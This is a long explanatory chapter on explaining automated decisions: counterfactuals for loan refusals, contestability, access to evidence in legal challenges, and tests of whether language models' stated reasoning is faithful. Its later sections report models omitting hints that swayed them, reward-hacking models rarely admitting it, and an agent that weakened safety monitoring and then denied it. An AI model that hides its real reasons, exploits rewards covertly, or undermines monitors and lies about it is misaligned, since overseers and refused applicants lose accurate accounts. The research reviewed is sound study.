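After running version 1 on the other three rows of the table, the lender can tell the applicant, for example, "If you had had a steady income and no missed payment, we would have approved the loan." This is a counterfactual explanation, which gives changes to the input that would have changed the result. It doesn't describe how the model works, so the applicant can use it without understanding the model, and the lender can give it without publishing the model.

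In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using counterfactual explanations for automated decisions about people. They hoped the explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time. Later authors have doubted that counterfactual explanations help much with contesting a decision.

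### Searching for the nearest different result

Many changes could turn a refusal into an approval, so the method looks for the smallest. For an applicant x, it searches for an input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ is the desired score and d measures distance. The first term penalises inputs that miss the desired score, and the second penalises inputs that differ a lot from the applicant's. The software repeats the search with increasing values of λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The search resembles training in reverse, because it keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the data instead of adjusting the weights to suit the data.

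As a first choice of distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum covers all the features. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k usually varies from person to person, so a change counts for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the explanation shorter.

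The formula fails for some yes-or-no facts. If more than half of the applicants have never missed a payment, the median absolute deviation of that fact is 0, and the formula divides by zero. Counting how many facts change is simpler for the loan model.

### When no single change is enough

For the applicant in the bottom row, the nearest approval is two changes away, because changing either fact alone leaves the refusal in place.

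Lawyers often ask whether an outcome would have happened "but for" some fact. Neither of the applicant's two facts passes this test, because each is enough for a refusal on its own and removing only one would not change the decision.

Wachter and colleagues derive their method from a similar condition in the theory of knowledge. Under that condition, a fact q explains why someone believes p if they would not believe p were q false. "No steady income" fails this condition. "No steady income and a missed payment" also fails, because changing either fact makes the statement false, but the lender would still refuse. "No steady income or a missed payment, or both" passes, because it is false only for approved applicants. Few people would think of putting it that way, and it is safer to state the new values and the result: with a steady income and no missed payment, the applicant would be approved.

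The applicant also needs to know that no smaller change would have worked. The lenient model, which refuses only people in the bottom row, would also approve this applicant after both changes, even though one would be enough. If the lender guarantees that the double change is the nearest one, the applicant can infer that each single change leads to refusal, and so knows the decision in all four rows. This is a simple case of Günther and colleagues' result that a counterfactual can be uninformative about a complex model unless it is certain to be the nearest. Such a guarantee is rare in practice. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that most methods search by rules of thumb and find a close counterfactual, but not necessarily the closest.

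### Which change to report

There may be several nearest changes. Under the one-fact model, either change alone would get our applicant approved, so a letter that mentioned only income would be true but would leave out the other option. The letter would also have to warn against making both changes, because a counterfactual holds only if everything else stays the same.

The choice of distance can matter even more. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. One black student had an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Three measures of distance gave three answers:

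| Distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The first measure treats one grade point as equal to one exam point, although exam scores vary far more than grades. As a result, it recommends a grade average outside the normal range, and for another student it recommended an average of −1.6. The other two measures give sensible numbers, but neither is uniquely correct.

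All three counterfactuals change the student's race, which shows that this prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, even though the same network scored those students. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

People can't act on a counterfactual that requires them to change their race or undo a missed payment. Our applicant can only wait until the payment is more than two years old. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, so that at least one might involve something they can change.

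### Changing the record and changing the world

The search changes one entry in the model's input and holds the others fixed, but a person who acts on the result may change several things at once. Our applicant might move to another town for a steady job and miss a payment because of the cost of moving. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) cites Karimi and colleagues, who argue that advice should therefore recommend actions and should come from a causal model that includes the actions' side effects.

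Wachter and colleagues knew that they were treating features as independent. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and that independence is a sensible assumption when someone is checking a file for mistakes. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's income, the payment record doesn't change. This is a good reason to use counterfactuals for finding errors, but it doesn't make them reliable as advice.

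Changing a person's record can also reverse a decision without changing the outcome it is meant to predict. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and found that it refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. Asking for 38 more would hardly have made the applicant more likely to repay. They argue that recourse should change both the decision and the outcome that the lender is trying to predict.

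### Does a nearby approval show that the refusal was wrong?

Recourse takes the original decision as correct. Someone who contests it needs evidence that it was wrong, and Freiesleben and colleagues define two ways in which it could be:

- A decision is **normatively correct** if it matches the fact the decision-maker cares about. A lender that wants to lend to people who will repay should approve exactly those people.
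- A decision is **epistemically correct** if it is right given the features the lender considers. The lender should approve exactly when p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability of repayment among people with features x, and τ is the lowest probability the lender will accept.

"Normative" here refers to the lender's own aim, whether or not that aim is good. If nine in ten people with certain features default, refusing the tenth, who would have repaid, is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. The actual decision can also be epistemically incorrect, because the lender's estimate of p or the recorded features may be wrong.

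Explanations are supposed to expose wrong decisions by conflicting with common sense. For example, a counterfactual explanation might show that an almost identical person would have received a different decision. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that even if both people deserve the same decision, the conflict does not show which of the two decisions is wrong.

The proof uses a hypothetical lender whose applicants each have one feature, x, between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repayment. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5, but for applicants whose x is below 0.5, its model wrongly estimates the chance as 2x. An applicant at 0.20 is therefore estimated at 0.40 and refused, while one at 0.26 is estimated at 0.52 and approved. Both should be refused, so the approval is the wrong decision.

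LIME has a similar weakness. Above 0.5, the same model estimates the chance of repayment as 2 − 2x, which falls as the true chance rises. LIME would report a negative coefficient for an applicant at 0.6, who could rightly object that it should be positive. But the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, so the conflict proves only that some estimates are wrong, not that the decision is.

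The argument is less convincing for anchors, which are rules identifying the facts that were enough for a result. Suppose it is common sense that long-term borrowers with large savings deserve approval, and an anchor shows that the model refuses people with long loans and a poor current account. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this conflict, too, reveals only an error in some nearby case. But if the common-sense rule is correct and covers the applicant, the refusal itself is wrong. Their counterexample avoids this only because the common-sense rule doesn't cover the person in it. In practice, the difficulty is proving that such a rule is correct.

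The German applicant also has a stronger case than the general argument suggests. If asking for more money never makes repayment more likely, this person was at least as good a risk at 1,344 as at 1,382. The lender must therefore either reverse the refusal at 1,344 or admit that its model approves people it should refuse. However, the example comes from a deliberately overgrown decision tree that classified 68% of test cases correctly. Approving everybody would have been slightly more accurate, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks.

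### Three stronger grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that three other kinds of evidence can justify overturning a decision: conflicting predictions from equally good models, wrong input values, and evidence the lender overlooked.

Suppose the lender could have trained 100 equally good models, of which 40 would have approved the applicant and 60 would have rejected them. Only one decision is correct, so at least 40 of the models are wrong about this person. In general, the probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong about a person is at least the share of models in the minority.

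A 60–40 split does not prove that the refusal was wrong, because the 60 models that refuse may be the correct ones. The theorem shows that there is an error among the models but not which models make it, much as a counterfactual shows that there is an error among the neighbours but not where. The split does show that the result depended on an arbitrary choice, and a lender with no reason to prefer its own model would struggle to defend the refusal. That is a good reason to review the case.

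An applicant has a more direct argument when the input values were wrong. If the model is otherwise correct and the true values would have produced a different result, the original decision was epistemically incorrect. The model's correctness is a strong assumption, but a lender that uses the model to refuse people can hardly reject that assumption.

In the loan example, an applicant with a steady income whose file wrongly records a missed payment can get the refusal reversed by proving the mistake. The applicant in the bottom row can't, even if their missed payment is also a mistake, because lacking a steady income is enough for a refusal. The lender should still correct that applicant's file, but the score will stay at 0.

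An applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model does not use. Version 1 has no input for why someone missed a payment, so it treats a person whose bank lost the transfer the same as someone who ran out of money. Freiesleben and colleagues call such evidence "overruling" if it moves the true probability of repayment across the lender's threshold. They argue that lenders should accept it because using more evidence, if done perfectly, does not increase the number of normatively incorrect decisions on average.

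The proof works only if the threshold is 50%. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 82% of a group would repay. The lender approves the whole group, and 18% of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then splits the group into equal halves with repayment chances of 90% and 74%. The lender approves the first half, where 10% of its decisions are wrong, and refuses the second, where 74% are wrong because those applicants would have repaid. Its overall error rate rises to 42%.

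Weighting errors by their cost to the lender repairs the theorem. A lender with a threshold of 80% implicitly treats a default as four times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid, and with that weighting the new evidence does help. But the principle then serves the lender's interests, and more good borrowers may be refused. Freiesleben and colleagues also acknowledge that the lender usually has no model that can take the new evidence into account, so the applicant has to persuade a person.

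### Enough to start a review

Huang and Grote defend a more modest use of counterfactuals. They count a decision as contestable if the person affected has enough evidence to trigger a review, even if that evidence isn't enough to overturn the decision. The evidence has to show a serious possibility of error, but the reviewer can settle whether there was one.

Huang and Grote give the example of an employer's model that rejects an applicant called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got Kenji the job is one more year of experience, but being white would also have been enough. They argue that Kenji may rely on the counterfactual about race, even though it involves a larger change, because race is not an admissible reason for the decision.

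The theorems of Freiesleben and colleagues do not contradict this, because they concern errors about probabilities, not ethical objections. A model could predict job performance accurately and still treat Kenji unlawfully. The counterfactual would then be direct evidence of that unlawful treatment, with no need to infer an error nearby.

Counterfactuals about admissible features are weaker evidence even for granting a review. Any threshold leaves some people just below it, and each of them could point to a similar applicant who passed. If that were enough for a review, a great many refusals would qualify for one. The applicant needs something more, such as a recorded fact they can disprove or a change that would have helped but should not have.

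Private knowledge can also turn an ordinary counterfactual into useful evidence. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a patient called Yaojun, but would not if Yaojun were not vegan. Vegans often get too little iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. Yaojun can use the counterfactual to work out which medical record to bring, although it doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. That record is the kind of neglected evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend.

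Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactuals as organisations now provide them. The organisation usually chooses which ones to disclose, and it may prefer those that reveal nothing embarrassing. Explanations written for recourse also tend to leave out the features that matter for contesting a decision, such as race and age, because people can't change most of them. If the file contains a mistake, showing people their records is an easier and more reliable way to reveal it than giving them a counterfactual, which may not mention the wrong entry.

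The but-for test can also miss discrimination. An employer's model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were recorded as a white woman or a black man, but accept her if she were recorded as a white man. Finding this requires testing the two changes together. With three suspect features there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

### The outcomes of 168 cases

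Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that people who contest decisions need testable evidence more than explanations. Stewart draws on a survey of 168 cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as employment, housing, credit and policing. A challenger counted as having access to evidence if they obtained at least the system's outputs or could infer patterns in its behaviour. A win could be a judgment, a settlement of at least $50,000, a court order or a regulator's formal finding.

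| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challengers with access won 101 of 109 resolved cases (93%), and those without it won 1 of 11 (9%). Six of the eight losses with access were claims against online platforms, which Stewart attributes to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The quality of the explanation made little difference to challengers with access, who won 92% to 94% of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation, a vague one or none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access lost.

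Stewart does not interpret these figures causally and says they almost certainly reflect selection effects. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. People who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their claims, which removes likely losses from the group with access. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure in strong cases, and defendants may settle to avoid embarrassing disclosures. We therefore can't tell from the survey how many of the losing challengers would have won with better evidence.

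The classification is also uncertain. One researcher coded every case, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same judgement about access in 47. This tests the researcher's consistency, but a second person might have judged the cases differently. The paper's discussion lists claims against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as lost despite access, while its appendix records all three as having had no access. Counting the individual cases in the appendix gives 94 wins in 101 cases with access and 1 win in 14 cases without it.

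The gap is still very large on either count, but many of the entries are not challenges by a person who received a decision. They include an internal audit of Amazon's hiring tool and US government actions against companies that made false claims about their AI. The survey therefore better supports the claim that successful challenges usually involve access to evidence than the claim that access would help a typical refused applicant succeed.

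### A right to query the system

Stewart proposes that people should be able to test a system that has made a decision about them by submitting altered versions of their own data and seeing whether the result changes. They would choose the counterfactuals themselves instead of relying on the organisation to do so, and they would not have to file a lawsuit first.

Under the proposal, anyone who received an adverse decision could request access within 30 days and make up to 50 queries. The organisation would have to run them on the model version that made the decision, and if it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the person. Each query would return a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank, but no details of how the model works.

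A person would have grounds for appeal if a change that should be irrelevant turned their rejection into an acceptance, or moved them by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if they were already near the threshold. The organisation would then have to justify the difference. Stewart offers these limits as starting points for regulators to adjust.

In an invented example, a hiring model gives Maria, aged 58, a score of 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer might have a legitimate reason to value recent training, so this doesn't prove age discrimination, but the employer would have to state and defend that reason.

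Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend limited access of this kind, and Huang and Grote would add case workers, because people often don't know which facts about themselves are worth testing. The main objections are that applicants could use the answers to game the system, and that outsiders could reconstruct the model or infer private data from it. A limit on queries reduces both risks but makes it harder to find a fault. In areas such as fraud detection, where unrestricted access would help criminals, Stewart would require people to go through licensed representatives. A company might cheat by making its model behave better during tests, so Stewart also proposes unannounced inspections and penalties.

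Fifty queries may not be enough when no single change brings an approval. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 10 single changes and 45 pairs, which would take 55 queries to test. It is often quicker to change every suspect fact at once and, if the model approves, restore the original facts one at a time. Under version 1, our applicant would first test a steady income with no missed payment, and the model would approve. Restoring either original fact would bring back the refusal, so three queries would show that each fact was enough on its own for a refusal.

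## What a language model says about its own decision

Asking a language model why it refused a loan seems simpler than submitting altered applications, which is slow. Suppose the lender replaces version 1 with a language model, gives it the lending policy and our applicant's file, and gets the reply, "The applicant has no steady income and missed a payment, so I have refused the loan." This is a self-explanation, a model's own statement of why it gave an output. It is specific and easy to understand, and both claims about the applicant are true. But the loan officer who refused an application because it was nearly closing time could have written much the same sentence, so a self-explanation can include true claims about an applicant that were not the reason for the decision.

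### Reasons written before and after the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length, usually in a trace separate from the final answer. People can also ask a model to explain an answer it has already given.

A language model produces text one small piece at a time and computes each piece from all the text so far. Any reasoning it writes before its answer can therefore affect that answer. The prompt can also affect the answer directly, so a detail in the applicant's file can influence it without appearing in the reasoning.

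A language model can write its reasons before its answer without those reasons causing the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and has the model answer at that point. If the model already refuses a loan after the first sentence, and later sentences never change that answer, those later sentences probably didn't cause the refusal. They may still be accurate, and reasoning that did affect the answer may still leave out something important.

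When someone asks for an explanation afterwards, the model writes new text based on the conversation, which contains both the application and the refusal. It can work out a plausible reason from these. Another model that had no part in the decision could do the same. The model may also be wrong about what it did. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

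The trace and the explanation given to the user can contradict each other. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that wrote in its trace that it was guessing, then made a reasoned case for option C in its final answer. The paper found that such mismatches were more common when models were told to skip the trace or keep it short. A company that shortens the trace to save money may therefore get less reliable explanations.

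### Testing stated reasons with a cue

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons without looking inside the model. They ask a question, then ask it again with an added cue that should not matter, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the answer changes to B, the cue probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the stated reasons mention the cue.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the worked examples in the prompt always listed the correct answer first, and models followed this pattern in their own answers. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the models' written reasoning did not mention such cues.

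In 2025 Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in their reasoning in less than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of which anyone can download and run, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to the size of the model. It also depended on the hint:

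| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 53.9% |
| Data tags list B as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer B by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the judge, here another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3%. Finding the word "professor" in a trace is much easier than deciding whether the model acknowledged relying on the professor. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the judge used a broader definition. Each question also ran only once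 with each hint and once without, so a model with no stable answer may sometimes have switched by chance and had no influence from the hint to report.

An applicant would normally see only the final answer. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress what they know, but the prompt told them to select one answer, which gave them little reason to explain themselves in the final answer. Either way, a lender that passed on only the final answer would withhold most of the acknowledgements.

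Newer models still omit influences from their stated reasoning. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, many of them from 2026, with cues about the user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals the user's politics. Each cue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it arrived either in the user's message or through a software tool. Because a model can mention a preference and then follow it without saying so, Gema and colleagues looked for reasoning that recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

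Every model recorded such decisions less often when the cue came through a tool or when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. The rate was 8 to 77 percentage points lower with tools than with user messages. A lending model that looks up an applicant's file and old emails would face both conditions.

Some of these answers would have matched the cue anyway, because each preference had only two sides and the answers followed the cue about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without a cue. They also tried telling the models to name the source of every relevant fact. This narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven models, but for four of them this was mainly because they mentioned cues in the user's message less often.

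The test can expose an omission, but passing it clears a model only of hiding the cue that the researchers tried.

### Ordinary questions and loan applications

Few real prompts contain a planted hint, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalisation in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", so that a consistent model would answer yes to one and no to the other. Each model answered every question ten times. They flagged a pair if the model was far more accurate on one question than the other and its errors leaned towards the answer, yes or no, that it generally favoured for that kind of question.

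When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs of the first question and 126 of 200 runs of the second. Either argument might convince someone who saw only that one, but the model can't have been applying both as general rules.

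The share of flagged pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reasoning trace to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a question might change which facts a model recalls, which could produce the same pattern. But they could partly detect a model's leaning towards yes or no in its internal state before the reasoning began, which suggests at least some of the arguments were rationalisations.

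A study of loan decisions comes closer to our applicant's situation. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models up to 2,500 invented loan applications, each in two versions that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion. If religion made no difference, about as many decisions would flip from refusal to approval as from approval to refusal. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, favoured formally written applications by 4.4 points but usually didn't cite their tone.

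In one pair of loan applications, Claude refused the first and treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern. It approved the other version, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. A refused applicant who read only the first explanation would have seen a true and relevant fact but no sign that religion might have mattered.

A single flip like this could be chance, because the model answered each version only once, so the evidence is the imbalance across all the applications. Another language model wrote the altered versions and may sometimes have changed more than the intended detail, although a quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors.

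The researchers counted a factor as mentioned even if the model dismissed it. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the decision. A model could write this and still be influenced by the background, and the method would not report that influence.

### Predicting the next answer

A self-explanation can omit something and still be informative. Researchers measure this by showing someone a model's answer to one case and asking them to predict its answers to similar cases, first without the explanation and then with it. Someone who knows only that version 1 refused the applicant in the bottom row might predict that a steady income would lead to approval. Learning from the explanation that either fact alone leads to refusal would correct this prediction.

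Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A negative gain means that the explanations mislead.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most were real records on topics such as heart disease, income and staff leaving their jobs, and the two records in a pair differed in at most two features. Five language models, some of them among the 18, predicted the tested models' decisions. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, by 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used human judges as well as models, and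 Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and again killed the men. The average gain was 6% on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes cases.

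Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gains fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. Explanations from a model that had no part in the decision could therefore provide about nine-tenths of the benefit, much as the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study could guess what the readers of the job file would report.

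Such guesses work best when a model decides for ordinary reasons. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched for unexpected behaviour, mostly in real conversations, and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", leaving the arithmetic unchanged, the model made the mistake once in 30. Someone explaining the error from general knowledge might never think of the names.

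Researchers planted hints in prompts and asked models whether removing the hint would change their answer. Before any special training, Qwen3-8B nearly always said yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B nearly always said no, whether or not the hint had mattered, so neither model's replies were useful for telling whether it had.

Models also have trouble proposing a change themselves. In 2025, Harry Mayne and others asked models for the smallest change that would alter a decision. Arcuschin and colleagues note in their paper on loans that the models tended to suggest changes that were too large or too small. If the suggested change was too small, our applicant could make it and be refused again.

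### Training models to report accurately

A model may know more about its decisions than it normally reports. To find out, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two items of one kind, such as flats. Five attributes described each item, and each attribute had a random weight w between −100 and 100. The character chose the item with the higher total

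Σ wᵢ × oᵢ

where oᵢ is the item's value on attribute i, adjusted to a common scale. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of these choices without ever showing them the weights. They then worked out from new choices which weights the models were actually using, and separately asked the models to state them.

| Correlation between stated and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
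|---|---|---|
| Original models, not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models did no better than chance or only slightly better, so common sense can't explain the later reports. For the bottom row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports about half the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved reports about new characters, whose preferences the models had never learned from examples, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

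This is good evidence that a language model can describe how it decides, but it concerns general tendencies. The models described how heavily they weighed attributes in a kind of choice, rather than explaining a particular result. Plunkett and colleagues also say they did not test for introspection. Learning to choose like a character may have taught the models to describe that character's preferences without needing to examine their own processing.

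Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of their prompt edits, and the training carried over to planted hints, which were not in the training data. When a user's stated opinion had changed Qwen3-8B's verdict on a personal dispute, the trained model recognised this 82% of the time. It reported an influence in 9% of the cases where there was none. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. On new cases, those explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

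Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so the explanation may come from a different version than the one that made the decision. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. This kept the model's replies to ordinary prompts almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions about itself.

### Introspection or a good guess

People usually know whether they are hungry without watching themselves eat. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain "privileged access", which means knowing about one's own states in a way that nobody else can. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the corresponding hypothesis that language models can report on internal processes that an outsider could not reliably infer from the models' behaviour.

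Nisbett and Wilson's standard for people, that a report must be more accurate than an outsider's guess, also applies to language models. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with privileged access should do better than another model with the same external information.

That paper applied the test to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Earlier work had found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But other models that read the same prompt and sentence could judge the temperature just as well. The model was judging by the style of the text, so when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the true setting was.

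Felix Binder and colleagues obtained a more favourable result in 2024. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour, and the first did better. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the objection that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model is most similar to itself. It accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than others, but does not regard this as proof that they examine their own processing.

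Similarity may also explain part of the result in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025). They trained several models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B, and scored how well the descriptions matched reference ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, compared with 40 for a method that required no training. Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model of the same size, scored 70 after the same training. But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77, so the advantage over Qwen3-8B was not exclusive to Llama-3.1-8B.

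Li and colleagues found a similar advantage when models predicted whether removing a hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of model families and found none. They trained both Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 examples of one model's behaviour, then did the same with the other model's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. They are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or it may need more training to appear in their more varied cases.

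*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cites a proposal for an even stricter comparison, in which a model must beat any outside method that needs no more computation than the model's own report. In the experiments the paper examined, a simple statistical predictor that used only a numerical representation of the input did as well as the model.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried a more direct approach in 2025. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Lindsey added an activity pattern, such as one corresponding to writing in capital letters, to a model's internal state while it handled a simple request. The model then had to detect the change. The researcher knows the right answer in advance, and someone who reads only the prompt can't tell that anything has changed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) counts this line of work among the positive results, but argues that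 accurate reports alone often can't establish introspection, and that researchers also need evidence from inside the model that the same process produced both the behaviour and the report.

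## Explanations drawn from a model's internals

Researchers can also look for the causes of an answer in the network's computation, without relying on what the model writes about itself. Each layer of a language model turns lists of numbers, called activations, into new lists. Anyone with the weights can record all these numbers. But a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated things, so the recording explains very little until someone finds meaningful units in it.

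### Tracing a route and testing it

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way to find such units and follow their influence:

1. Train a second network, the replacement model, to imitate parts of the original using units of which only a few are active at a time. These units, called features, often respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas.
2. Label the features by reading texts that activate them.
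3. For one prompt, calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the output, and keep the links that matter most. The result is called an attribution graph.
4. Suppress or boost features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

With LIME and SHAP, a "feature" was an input such as income. Here it is a pattern of activity inside the network.

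*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, using 30 million features. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

After three steps, this is still only a hypothesis, because a network can hold information without using it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations. A probe can be perfectly accurate about information the model doesn't use. A language model given our applicant's file may well encode that the applicant rents by the week, whether or not this affects the refusal.

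The graph also describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. In tests on a smaller model, the largest replacement chose the same next word as the original for only half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers add corrections that make the outputs match exactly on each prompt they trace, but two networks can compute the same output in different ways.

The fourth step addresses both problems because it changes the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, applied to an intermediate step. If the Texas features had been a by-product that had no effect on the answer, or if the graph had been an inaccurate description of the original model, the answer would probably have stayed the same.

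A medical example comes closer to a decision. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which one further symptom to check. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not include its name. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits the bile disorders the model had also represented.

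Interventions also have limits. The researchers often push a feature to the opposite of its normal value, which may put the network in a state it never reaches in ordinary use. Overdetermination is another problem, because suppressing one of two sufficient causes leaves the output unchanged. This is probably common, since Lindsey and colleagues found several routes running in parallel in almost every prompt they investigated.

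### How a model adds 36 and 59

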